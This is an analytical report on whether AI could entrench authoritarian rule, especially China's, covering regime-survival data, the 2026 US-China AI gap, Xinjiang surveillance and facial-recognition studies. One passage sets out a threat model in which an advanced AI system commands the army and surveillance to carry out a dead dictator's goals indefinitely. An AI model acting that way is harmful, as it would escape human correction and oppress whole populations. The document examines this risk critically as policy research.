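# Permanent authoritarian rule in a world with two AI powers

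## How authoritarian regimes end, and what two AI powers would change

An authoritarian regime, or autocracy, is a government that its citizens cannot remove through free and competitive elections. About half of the world's countries have one, according to figures from the research institute V-Dem, cited by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Few have lasted a century. The question here is whether artificial intelligence could help autocracies last longer, particularly one that is among the world's two leading AI powers when the other is a democratic rival.

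In a bipolar AI world, two states or blocs, called poles, have far more AI, economic and military power than everyone else. They hold most frontier AI capability (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day), and neither can dictate to the other. The United States and China come closest to this today, and China is the only candidate for an authoritarian pole.

A regime can outlive many rulers. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) defines a regime as the basic formal and informal rules that determine which group leaders can come from and who has a say in choosing them and setting policy. When those rules change, the regime ends, even if another autocracy replaces it. Iran's monarchy, for example, ended in 1979, when power passed from the shah to a clerical Supreme Leader. Between the Second World War and 2010, only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the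 regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy.

A regime's hazard is the chance that it falls in any given year. Geddes and colleagues found a median lifetime of 14 years among 280 regimes, which implies a hazard of a little under 5% a year if the hazard is constant. Entrenchment is a lasting drop in the hazard, whatever the cause. Lock-in is entrenchment so strong that a regime or its values will very probably last indefinitely.

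Even a regime likely to last for centuries may be far from permanent. With a constant hazard (the annual chance of falling) of 0.1%, a regime would have a median life of nearly 700 years but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. Lock-in requires the hazard to keep falling, fast enough that the total risk over all future years is small. If the hazard were 1% a year for the first decade and then halved every ten years, the regime would have about an 82% chance of never falling. Nearly all the evidence, from any country, concerns hazards over years and decades, so any claim about lock-in is an extrapolation from it.

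### Five ways out of power

Authoritarian regimes have ended through foreign intervention, popular revolt, coups and defection by insiders, failed succession, and a change of belief among the rulers or the ruled. The best-known count covers rulers rather than regimes. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik examined authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008, excluding those who died of natural causes or left through a constitutional process such as an election, a vote of a ruling body or a hereditary succession. He could establish how 303 of them lost power. Insiders (members of the inner circle, the government or the security forces) removed 205, and popular uprisings removed 32.

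Rulers who last a long time leave office differently from other rulers. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) found that post-Cold War rulers who had held power for twenty years or more most often left by dying in office. Revolt was the next most common exit, and coups were fairly rare.

| How the ruler left | Forced exits, 1946–2008 (Svolik) | Rulers of 20 years or more, after the Cold War (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz) |
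|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 68% | 10% |
| Popular uprising | 11% | 24% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 10% | no separate figure |
| Assassination | 7% | no separate figure |
| Foreign intervention | 5% | rare |
| Death in office | outside the count | 31% |

Svolik's explanation for the difference is that a ruler who survives long enough has usually stripped his allies of the means to threaten him. Stalin ruled until he died of a stroke, and Saddam Hussein until a foreign army removed him. But revolts and defections overlap more than the table suggests. In December 1989, a rally called by the Romanian government turned against Nicolae Ceaușescu. He ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd, protests spread across the country, and the army refused to go on using force. Within three days he was under arrest. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz regard this as common: visible splits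 in the elite encourage people to protest, and once the streets are full, the security forces usually decide whether the ruler stays. A technology that could replace soldiers would therefore affect revolts as well as coups.

Authoritarian regimes usually survive a ruler's natural death in office. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die* (2016) reports on all 79 autocrats who died this way between 1946 and 2012. A year later, the regime was intact in 87% of cases, compared with 43% after other kinds of exit. Selection explains part of the difference, since a ruler who dies in office has by definition kept enough elite support to stay in power until then. Institutions also matter. Highly personalised dictatorships collapsed at the leader's death 22% of the time, and institutionalised ones 6% of the time. Guinea's regime collapsed in 1984, when the army seized power before a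 successor to Sékou Touré had been chosen, then disbanded the ruling party and abolished the constitution.

Foreign intervention accounts for only 16 of the 303 removals in Svolik's data, though his period includes no world war. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies, from 1789 to 2016. In its data, regime breakdowns through wars between states came in waves, peaking around the Napoleonic wars and the end of the Second World War.

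Change of belief is the hardest to count, and none of these datasets has a category for it. The closest category in Djuve and colleagues' data is guided liberalisation, in which the incumbents themselves open up the system. It is the third most common ending, behind military coups and a mixed group of other changes that incumbents steered, and it peaked in the 1820s, in the 1860s and around the end of the Cold War. It both overcounts and undercounts changes of belief. It includes some rulers who liberalise because they fear a revolution, without having changed their minds, and it misses the soldier who has stopped believing and won't shoot, who is counted as part of an uprising or a coup.

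How long a regime lasts depends heavily on who runs it. In *The Politics of Dictatorship*, Frantz and Ezrow (2011) distinguish single-party regimes, military regimes and personalist ones, in which neither a party nor the army as an institution constrains the ruler. They argue that officers can unseat a leader most easily because they have both an organisation and weapons. Party elites have only the organisation, and a personalist ruler's followers often have neither. The median military or personalist regime in Geddes and colleagues' data lasted 8 years. Personalist rulers are hard to unseat, but their regimes tend to end when they lose power. Dominant-party regimes and monarchies lasted much longer, close to the 23-year median for unbroken stretches of autocracy in another dataset. About 13% of military regimes failed each year, compared with about 2% of monarchies.

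These lifetimes depend on what counts as a new regime. Djuve and colleagues set a lower threshold and find 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues find 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes over the same countries and years. China's regime is unusually long-lived on any of the usual definitions. The Communist Party has ruled for 77 years, since 1949, while the Soviet Union lasted 69. The Party's risk of losing power in any given year was probably low even before AI, which matters when judging how much camera networks or language models contribute to its stability.

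Hazards from different causes also add up. If insiders accounted for two-thirds of a 5% yearly hazard of the regime ending, and some technology removed that part completely, the regime's median life would rise from about 14 years to about 41. The regime would be much more entrenched but still far from permanent. To last indefinitely, it would have to eliminate every hazard and keep any from returning.

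### The claim that AI could close them

80,000 Hours uses the term "stable totalitarianism" for a totalitarian regime that lasts many millennia, or for ever. An earlier version of its article *Risks of stable totalitarianism* connects the worry to the economist Bryan Caplan and the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord calls the wider class of such outcomes "unrecoverable dystopia", in which humanity survives but in a terrible condition it can no longer escape. Totalitarian regimes are autocracies that demand the complete subservience of the whole population. Authoritarian rule in one of two AI powers could become permanent without going that far, so the question here is somewhat broader than the one 80,000 Hours asks.

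The argument is that AI could block each of the ways authoritarian regimes end. Military AI could make a state too strong to invade. Automated surveillance could find the organisers of a revolt before they recruit anyone. Most coups and many revolts have needed people who might refuse a ruler's orders, and a ruler would no longer depend on such people if machines did the work of soldiers, police and censors. Language models that keep to an official line could shape what citizens read and what officials learn. Even a dictator's death might not end his rule. 80,000 Hours suggests that he might extend his life, or instruct an advanced AI system to keep pursuing his goals after he dies. The system would control the army and the surveillance apparatus, and digital error correction would keep its goals from drifting. The strongest version of this proposal for rule after death assumes AGI, meaning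 AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human can.

Some of these steps are more speculative than others. Police forces already use automated surveillance, but no government has handed its army to an AI system that would keep carrying out a ruler's orders after his death.

Most early discussion pictured a single government ruling the whole world, because it would have no rival left to defeat it. 80,000 Hours thinks a totalitarian group may be more likely to take control of one great power and entrench itself there. Without conquering anyone, that group would in expectation control a significant share of humanity's future, including a say over matters such as who governs space. David Althaus, commenting on the 80,000 Hours article, notes that it puts the chance of a totalitarian regime controlling the entire world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. He gives a considerably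 higher probability that such a regime will control a non-trivial fraction of the future, though he says he hasn't thought about it much.

A second AI power could either shorten or prolong authoritarian rule. Caplan expects the example and pressure of freer rival states to bring such regimes down eventually. But a rival can also help an autocrat stay in power. It gives him an enemy to invoke and a reason to build his system of control faster, and insiders who fear that enemy more than they fear him may unite behind him.

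There are good reasons to doubt the whole claim. No totalitarian state has come close to the dominance or permanence it describes. The Nazis ruled for 12 years, and according to 80,000 Hours, no oppressive regime has kept an unchanging form for much more than a century. A dictator seeking permanent rule would have to solve hard technical problems, overcome fierce resistance, and then anticipate centuries of unpredictable social and technical change. New technology may also help his opponents, for instance by letting them share information. 80,000 Hours estimates that if permanent rule is technically possible and a dictator attempts it, he has about a 5% chance of success. It puts the overall risk over roughly the next century below 1%.

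80,000 Hours acknowledges that those figures are guesses. They are low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist, which seems less justified for a pole than for an ordinary dictatorship. Other countries have strong reason to stop an autocracy that is trying to take over the world, but much less reason to risk war with a heavily armed one that stays within its borders.

### How far apart the two powers are in December 2026

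American models lead, and the best estimates put Chinese models four to nine months behind. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026).

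Chinese models grew stronger over the summer. In July CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) at its release, though still behind the US frontier. The same month Moonshot, another Chinese company, presented Kimi K3, which ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a broad ranking of text models while costing 40% less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the US lead might have collapsed.

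The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government evaluators found Kimi K3 well behind the leading US models at offensive cyber tasks. CAISI attached a caution to its cyber estimate, which rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are both open-weight, so four months is also a rough estimate of China's lag, though an optimistic one for Beijing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late November that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls on chips, China's still-maturing chip industry and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

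The gap sounds much smaller when reported as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for a 2.7% gap between the top models, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from Chinese state media, gave around 3% in October. These percentages are differences in scores, and a difference of a few per cent can take months to close. Estimates in months also have limits. CAISI compares publicly released models, so its eight-month estimate excludes whatever the companies keep for internal use. A six-month lag also means a larger difference in capability when progress is fast than when it is slow.

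The gap in computing power is wider than the gap in model quality, though the counts are older and rougher. Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that about 75% of the computing performance in their dataset was in the United States and 15% in China, as of early 2025. The dataset covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world total. The United States also leads in private investment in AI, with $285.9 billion according to Caixin Global. China's advantage is the number of companies it has developing AI. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, compares three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones, so the failure of one company would do China little harm.

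The world is roughly bipolar in AI, with one power ahead. Whether China remains the second power or slips back to being a close follower probably depends more on chips than on talent.

China supplies most of the evidence because no other authoritarian state is near the frontier of AI, and because its police, courts and censors already use the technology. The evidence on revolt includes the policing platform in Xinjiang, purchases of facial recognition after local protests, the language models in police stations, courts and prisons, and the pandemic Health Code app. The 1989 crackdown in Beijing is evidence on defection, since it depended on soldiers obeying orders. The evidence on belief includes Chinese chatbots that keep to the Party line and the Soviet collapse, which is also the main test of how a freer rival affects a regime. Iran, the US chip controls and the strategies Americans have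 proposed for dealing with China concern pressure from abroad. AI has no track record on succession yet, so the argument there is almost entirely about what AGI would make possible.

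## Xinjiang's policing platform: from collected data to detention

Police surveillance guards against popular revolt more directly than against the other ways a regime can fall. Chinese authorities have taken it furthest in Xinjiang, a north-western region that is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. From late 2016, the authorities held up to a million of these people in "political education" camps, according to estimates that Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) treats as credible. A police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform helped officials decide whom to investigate and detain.

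Most of what outsiders know about the platform comes from two sources. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officers used and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to analyze its code. The researchers couldn't log in, and they never saw the central system. The other source is the China Cables, classified Chinese documents from 2017 that the ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, published in November 2019.

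### From a record to a camp

The platform drew its data from machines and officials. Cameras, some with facial recognition, recorded people and cars. "Wifi sniffers" picked up the identifying addresses of phones and computers, and gates at some checkpoints read phone identifiers without the owners' knowledge. Petrol stations made drivers swipe an ID card before filling up. The platform also appears to have used records of parcel deliveries and household electricity. Officials typed in much of the rest, including a person's height, blood type, religious status, bank account and contacts abroad. The platform linked all of this to the person's national ID number.

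Much of the system seems to have run on simple if-then rules. For example, if the person driving a car was not its registered owner, an officer had to investigate. Human Rights Watch could not tell how far the central system also used more sophisticated algorithms, and suspected that the authorities had oversold the technology.

When the platform flagged someone, it sent an "investigative mission" to an officer's phone, with the person's details and the reason for suspicion. If a household had used an unusual amount of electricity, the officer saw the dates and meter readings and went to find out why. The officer chose an answer from a drop-down menu, which included innocent reasons, such as new appliances or renovation, and "no explanation", which marked the person as suspicious. In many missions the officer also had to record whether the person used any of 51 listed internet tools, including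 WhatsApp, Viber and many virtual private networks (which hide what a user does online). The officer then reported whether the case needed further investigation.

The process was faster at checkpoints. The app's code indicates that when the platform recognised someone on a list, officers could receive an instruction to collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim set off an alarm at the entrance to a shopping mall a week after his release from a detention centre. Police told him that they updated the list every day and that he should stay away from public places.

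Local officials then decided what to do with each person. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), one of the China Cables, told prefectures to weigh the "tags" that the platform had attached to each person and choose accordingly between criminal detention, interrogation, "education and training" (the official term for the camps) and surveillance. People with several tags counted as more dangerous and received harsher treatment.

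The tags covered a wide range of ordinary behaviour. Human Rights Watch found 36 types of person marked for special attention, including people who seldom used their front door, had given up their smartphone, had too many children or had collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". Officers also had to investigate the relatives of anyone who had opened a new phone account. The Command's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) listed 4,122 people for opening and closing an account with the same ID card at least three times.

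An official phoned one woman and asked how long she had had her number. When she said eleven years, he told her that she was lying and that it was seven. Frightened, she hung up by accident, then got a new SIM card using her son's ID. Two days later the authorities detained her and her son for buying the card and using it to call her daughter abroad.

Human Rights Watch concluded that most of the behaviour the platform singled out had no clear connection to terrorism, and found the word "terrorism" on only one page of the app. Police forces normally have some reason to avoid false positives, meaning innocent people flagged as threats. That reason was weak in Xinjiang, where official documents contained the instruction that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken". Human Rights Watch reads this as a goal of detaining as many "untrustworthy" people as possible.

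### One week in June 2017

Bulletin No. 14 shows most clearly what the flags led to. Between 19 and 25 June 2017, the platform sent local governments in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang the names of 24,412 "suspicious" people. After checking them, officials sent 15,683 to camps, put 706 in criminal detention and placed 2,096 under surveillance. They recorded another 5,508 as people they could not detain for the time being.

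| Prefecture | Flagged | Sent to camps | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 | 68% |
| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 | 75% |
| Kezhou (Kizilsu) | 2,596 | 737 | 28% |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 | 55% |
| Total given in the bulletin | 24,412 | 15,683 | 64% |

These figures don't quite add up. The four prefectures' flags come to 24,612, which is 200 more than the stated total, and the four outcomes come to 23,993, which is 419 less than that total. But the numbers for camps and criminal detention match their breakdowns, and Kashgar's outcomes add up to the number of people flagged there. The errors look clerical and are too small to change the finding that nearly two-thirds of the people flagged went to a camp.

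The bulletin has no category for people whom officials checked and cleared. Even if officials had cleared everyone whose outcome it doesn't list, that would be under 3% of the total. Officials were sending more than 2,000 people a day to camps, which can't have left much time to examine each case.

The differences between prefectures also suggest that the platform did not by itself decide what happened to the people it flagged. A flagged person in Hotan was more than twice as likely to go to a camp as one in Kezhou. People flagged in Hotan may have had more serious tags, but local officials may also have applied the same instructions more harshly. Multiplying the week's figures would not give a reliable annual total, because they come from the height of a campaign and the bulletin does not show how typical the week was.

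Bad data probably accounts for many of the 5,508 people whom officials could not yet detain. The bulletin lists as problems people who had moved away, phones registered under the wrong name and dead people whose documents others were still using. It also describes public officials and university students as "difficult to handle". The Command called people who were hard to check "risks within risks" and ordered local officials to track them down, rather than treating any of this as a reason to doubt the lists.

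### The officials behind the software

Automated enforcement means using software or machines to decide on or carry out coercion that officials used to handle. The Xinjiang platform automated part of the first step, choosing whom to investigate, and people did nearly everything else. From 2014, the authorities sent 200,000 cadres from government agencies, state companies and public institutions to visit residents regularly and report on them. A second campaign, from October 2016, required officials to stay in Muslim families' homes.

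That is roughly one visiting official for every 65 Turkic Muslims in the region. At the same ratio, covering all of China's 1.4 billion people would take more than 20 million officials, not counting police, checkpoint staff and camp guards. The comparison is crude, but it suggests why a government might confine this kind of control to one region. The work also wore officials out. One described colleagues whose eyes had grown "tired and reddened" from trying to keep up, and Human Rights Watch wondered how long the authorities could sustain it.

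Relying on so many helpers would ordinarily be a weakness, because any of them might refuse. The platform's app also partly addressed this problem by scoring officials on the tasks they completed, logging their locations when they submitted information and letting superiors monitor their work. Failing to meet the campaign's demands was dangerous, especially for officials from ethnic minorities, because the authorities also detained officials they thought disloyal. The regime still depended on its enforcers, but the software made shirking or quiet sympathy easier to notice.

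It is hard to tell whether all this made revolt less likely. The Chinese government says that Xinjiang has had no terrorist attack since the end of 2016, but its control over information from the region makes the claim difficult to check. Even if the claim is true, the platform may have contributed little. A government that locks up as many as one in thirteen people in a population will probably stop some attacks and a good deal of peaceful organising, even if its methods for choosing whom to detain are poor.

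### Why the Party moved to mass detention

The Chinese government describes its policy as prevention. According to the New Lines Institute's *The Evolution of China's 'Preventive Counterterrorism' in Xinjiang*, it argues that the measures let the state detect early signs of radicalisation and educate people at risk before they commit an attack. In a March 2019 white paper, the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. The region had suffered real violence, including the 2014 bombing of a market in its capital, Urumqi.

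The Chinese embassy in London called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news" and said there were no detention camps, only vocational education and training centres, according to Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019). But James Mulvenon, a specialist in authenticating classified Chinese documents, told the ICIJ that they matched every official template he had seen. Human Rights Watch's analysis of the policing app, published six months before the leak, also supports their authenticity. The app's code contains grounds for suspicion about phone accounts, mismatched identities and travel abroad that closely resemble those in the leaked bulletins.

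Greitens, Lee and Yazici (2020), in *Counterterrorism and Preventive Repression*, argue that detentions expanded when they did because Chinese leaders' perception of foreign danger had changed. In their account, leaders saw signs between 2014 and 2016 that Uyghurs were in contact with militant organisations in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and came to believe that Uyghurs at home were vulnerable to radicalisation by these groups. Arresting known militants would not protect people who might be radicalised later, so the Party set out to "immunise" everyone. In early 2017 it moved from selective repression, aimed at individuals for what they had done, to collective repression, aimed at a whole group. The argument depends on what leaders believed, so it would hold even if the actual threat was small.

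Greitens and her colleagues regard the three main rival explanations as incomplete rather than wrong. The first is the violence inside Xinjiang from the Urumqi riots of 2009 onwards. The second is the Party's broader turn towards assimilating minorities. The third is the appointment of Chen Quanguo as Xinjiang's Party secretary in August 2016, after which he set up a dense network of street-corner police stations like the one he had built in Tibet.

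The platform's rules lend some support to the foreign-threat argument, since they singled out people who had returned from abroad, stayed abroad "too long" or had links to someone overseas. The Command's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) listed 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas, 344 of them in Turkey. But fear of foreign militants doesn't easily explain why the rules also covered front doors and family size, and Chen's arrival fits the timing about as well. Most plausibly, perceived foreign danger helped set off the mass detentions, while the drive for assimilation broadened them and has sustained the pressure since. If so, the case is weak evidence that a rival power would make an autocracy more repressive, and Iran is a more direct test, because the danger that alarmed Beijing came from militant networks rather than another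 state.

### The Ethnic Unity Law and models for minority languages

A national law now backs the drive for assimilation. China passed the Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress on 12 March 2026, and it took effect on 1 July, according to Radio Free Asia's *Explained* (2026). The law makes Mandarin the basic language of instruction in schools and forbids parents to teach children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. By its terms, it also applies to offenders outside China. Beijing presents the law as a way to build a sense of national community, according to *Why China's ethnic unity law marks a shift towards assimilation* (Wei, 2026). Amnesty International's *China* (2026) objects that the ban on acts that "undermine ethnic unity" is so broad and undefined that officials could enforce it arbitrarily.

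In Domino Theory's *Anthropologist Gerald Roche on China's New Ethnic Unity Law*, Roche says he thinks the law mostly codifies what officials were already doing. It still spreads enforcement widely, making schools, museums, media platforms, families and security organs, among others, responsible for producing the right national consciousness, according to Leibold's *New Law Engineers Unity*. Some of the people it relies on may resist. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's New Ethnic Unity Law*, parents and other residents protested and boycotted schools when Inner Mongolia expanded teaching in Chinese in 2020, and the authorities then purged ethnic Mongolian officials they considered insufficiently committed.

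A law this broad creates far more material to monitor than officials can read. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, expect AI to help in three ways. It could police speech by finding and reporting forbidden content. It could learn minority languages from state-assembled data. It could also produce content that the state wants people to see under the law, and intelligence on people whom the state wants to watch. They base this on three articles of the law: Article 31 includes a duty to delete and report content, Article 15 promotes the digitalisation of minority languages, and Article 52 requires local governments to strengthen "early warning" of ethnic risks.

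For now, policing is weaker than many people assume. The models Lopez tested still wrote hate speech on request in Kazakh and Mongolian. This is only indirect evidence about surveillance, because a model that fails to refuse a request in Kazakh may still be able to sort Kazakh messages for the police. It does show that the controls on these models don't carry over reliably from Chinese to smaller languages. Lopez and Ottinger also find that the state has made progress in collecting language data, but commercial models have not yet benefited from it.

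The government is therefore developing its own tools. *The party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian think tank ASPI, describes systems for analysing public sentiment in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean text, audio and video. Some of these systems are already being tested. DeepSeek and most other commercial models can't do this well, because companies have little market incentive to build expensive models for so few speakers, but a state that cares about control has a reason to build them. If its models become good enough, they could take over much of the reading and listening that now requires officials who know the language, many of whom belong to the minorities they monitor. The state would still need people to visit homes and run the camps.

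## Facial-recognition purchases after protests: did demand for surveillance drive Chinese AI?

Police in China buy facial recognition from private companies. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) argues that local police buy the technology after unrest, that it makes later unrest less likely, and that the contracts help the companies develop more products. A regime could therefore become more entrenched while its AI industry advances.

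Economists have long expected autocracies to be bad at innovation, because inventors fear that the state will seize what they build, and rulers fear that growth and new technology will weaken them. In a world with two AI powers, an authoritarian power would have to give up some control to keep up with its rival if repression slowed its AI development, but it could keep up without loosening control if repression sped that development up.

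### How unrest leads to purchases

The study combines records of unrest, government purchases and new software. The unrest data come from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world, which lists 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter of these are protests. The rest are demands, such as calls for aid or a change of policy, and threats, such as threats to boycott. To track purchases, the researchers matched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other public security agencies. In one, from 2018, a city police department in the north-east ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. The researchers measured innovation by counting the software that the companies registered with the industry ministry.

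They then compared prefectures (the level of government below the province) quarter by quarter. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases of police facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This means that about 18 extra events were followed by roughly 0.7 extra contracts, compared with an average of 1.7. The average prefecture had only 2.4 events a quarter, so 18 more is a very large increase, and a single small protest would hardly change what the police bought.

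Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, and the rise that followed faded after one quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. All this suggests the police meant to use the technology and weren't just buying it for show.

Local officials have good reasons to buy surveillance equipment. *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that their promotions depend on preventing or ending unrest. An agency that doesn't spend its whole budget may also get a smaller one the next year, and surveillance equipment counts as a responsible way to spend the money.

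Unrest and purchases could still rise together for some other reason, such as fast economic growth. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but should have no other connection to police purchases. They combined 18 daily weather measurements, including rain, thunder and visibility, with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. A statistical procedure picked the combinations that best predicted local unrest, and the researchers used only this predicted part of the unrest to explain the purchases.

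The combination matters because weather alone doesn't strongly predict unrest. A thunderstorm may keep a local crowd from gathering on a day when people are protesting in other cities, but it makes no difference when nobody has a grievance to air.

This method gave a larger effect on purchases, 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, but those figures are probably somewhat high. The method divides the data at random, and when the researchers repeated it with 100 different random starting points, the median estimate was 0.24, which is still positive and close to the simple estimate of 0.2. The study's best-supported claim is that unrest leads to purchases.

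### Whether the purchases prevent unrest

It's harder to tell whether the technology works. Police buy the most facial recognition where there has been unrest, and places with unrest in one quarter tend to have it again in the next. A simple comparison could therefore make facial recognition look as if it caused protests.

Beraja and colleagues instead compared how prefectures responded to similar triggers. When weather and unrest elsewhere made local unrest more likely, less unrest occurred in prefectures that already had more police AI. Conditions one standard deviation more favourable to unrest led to about 17 extra events in a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, and about 13 in a prefecture whose stock was one standard deviation larger.

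The measured dampening was more than twice as strong for AI and cameras together, while cameras alone had no detectable effect. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, didn't significantly dampen unrest either. This counts against the idea that well-run local governments keen on technology simply have fewer protests.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on purchases. The main dampening effect is significant only at the 10% level in two of the four versions of the analysis. Police also chose where to build up their stock of AI, so its distribution isn't random, even though the weather may be close to it. With AI and cameras counted together, prefectures with larger stocks had more unrest than others in average conditions, perhaps because police were still buying where they expected trouble.

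The benefit also appears almost entirely when conditions favour unrest. In average conditions, a prefecture with one standard deviation more police AI had only 0.04 to 0.15 fewer events per quarter. Facial recognition seems to have made surges of unrest smaller but had little effect on everyday unrest. That is still valuable to a regime, since revolts grow out of surges.

News reports are an imperfect measure of unrest in a country that censors its press. Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors have mostly left local unrest alone, and that their counts are close to those from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia. They also find similar results for protests, demands and threats, even though the three differ in political sensitivity.

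These checks might miss one problem. Police who can identify a protester can also identify whoever filmed the protest. If people became more afraid to share footage after the cameras went up, all three kinds of event would appear less often in the news, even if just as many took place.

None of the mainland unrest in these years threatened the Communist Party's hold on power. A system that helps police track down people who march over unpaid wages may not help much when millions protest at once, or when the officers watching the screens sympathise with the crowd. The study therefore supports a claim about local disorder but provides only indirect evidence about the risk of the regime falling.

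### What police contracts did for the companies

The other half of the argument is about innovation. Beraja and colleagues call a contract politically motivated if a public security agency awarded it in a prefecture where unrest was above the median in the previous quarter. They can't observe motives, so some of these contracts were probably routine purchases that happened to follow unrest.

The study tracked each company's software before and after its first such contract. Within two years, companies with contracts had produced about 10 more products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of these were for commercial customers, such as shops, and three or four were for government. Their output had not been rising unusually fast before the contracts.

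But any government contract might help a company, so the researchers also compared these companies with others that won contracts from non-security agencies in places with equal unrest. The gap was about as large, but it shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for company size and contract value.

| Extra products after two years | Compared with companies without a contract | Compared with winners of other government contracts | Same comparison, adjusted for company size and contract value |
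|---|---|---|---|
| All software | 10.7 | 9.8 | 4.0 (not significant) |
| Government software | 3.5 | 2.2 | −0.1 (not significant) |
| Commercial software | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.0 (not significant) |

Beraja and colleagues object that this adjustment removes too much, because contracts help firms partly through the money they bring. That's fair, but if much of the benefit comes from money, a big contract to sort hospital records might have helped nearly as much as one to watch crowds. When the researchers used weather to predict where unrest would occur, a statistically significant increase of about four products remained after the same adjustment.

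Companies with politically motivated contracts also became about three times as likely to start exporting, but only about 1% of them exported anything between 2014 and 2021.

The researchers checked whether the contracts harmed other companies by drawing away engineers or customers, and found no sign of it. Oddly, though, companies that were headquartered in places with unrest but never won a contract produced about 24 more products in the two years after the unrest, more than twice the effect of winning a contract. Beraja and colleagues read this as suggestive evidence that the benefits spread to other companies. It seems more likely that large, fast-growing cities have both more unrest and more software, which is the problem the weather method was meant to solve.

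Software counts also have limits. They do track something meaningful, since companies with more registered products have higher market values, and the results hold when the researchers leave out minor updates. But the program that sorted products by type of customer was right only 72% of the time, so the split between government and commercial software is rough. Counting products also gives software that tallies a shop's visitors the same weight as a major advance in facial recognition. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that most of the products are "micro-inventions", small improvements within an existing technology.

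### Police data as a raw material

Facial-recognition software is trained on huge numbers of faces, seen from many angles and in different light. In China, the police have the largest supply of this data. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* whether access to it explains how the contracts affect companies.

The paper's example is a company that provides face-matching software to a city's police. The company trains a program to follow the same face from one street camera to another. It can then adapt the program, or reuse the data, to sell shops a product that follows customers from aisle to aisle. Reusing the data doesn't take it away from the police, but an engineer who is busy with a police contract can't build software for shops at the same time. The effect on commercial software therefore depends on whether the gains from data, and from learning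 how to handle it, outweigh the loss of staff and money to police contracts.

To isolate the role of data, the researchers compared companies whose first police contracts came from places with many high-resolution cameras per person with companies whose contracts came from places with few. Over three years, the data-rich contracts led to 1.9 more commercial products (20.2%) and 2.9 more government products than the data-poor ones.

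The winners of data-rich contracts were older and had already produced more software. But their lead in software output hadn't been growing before the contract, and the result held when the researchers left out Beijing and Shanghai or looked only at contracts outside a company's home province. Companies also bid less for data-rich contracts, which suggests they expected something besides the fee.

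Data probably accounts for less than half of the benefit. Companies with data-poor contracts still made about 5.8 more commercial products over the three years, compared with about 7.7 more for companies with data-rich contracts. The researchers did not see what data each company received, so they inferred it from the number of cameras. Some of the 5.8 may also come from data, since a city with few cameras still collects some data.

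Yang, one of the authors, attributes the success of Chinese facial-recognition companies partly to weak privacy protection. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage*, he says that such companies flourished in countries like China and languished in the United States and Europe. China has since tightened its rules for companies, but not for the police. Laursen reports in *China’s AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation* that draft rules from August 2023 would let security forces identify people by their faces without needing permission.

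### How much the loop explains

Beraja and colleagues claim only that AI contributes to China's stability and that repression contributes to its AI industry. They do not claim that either contribution is the main one.

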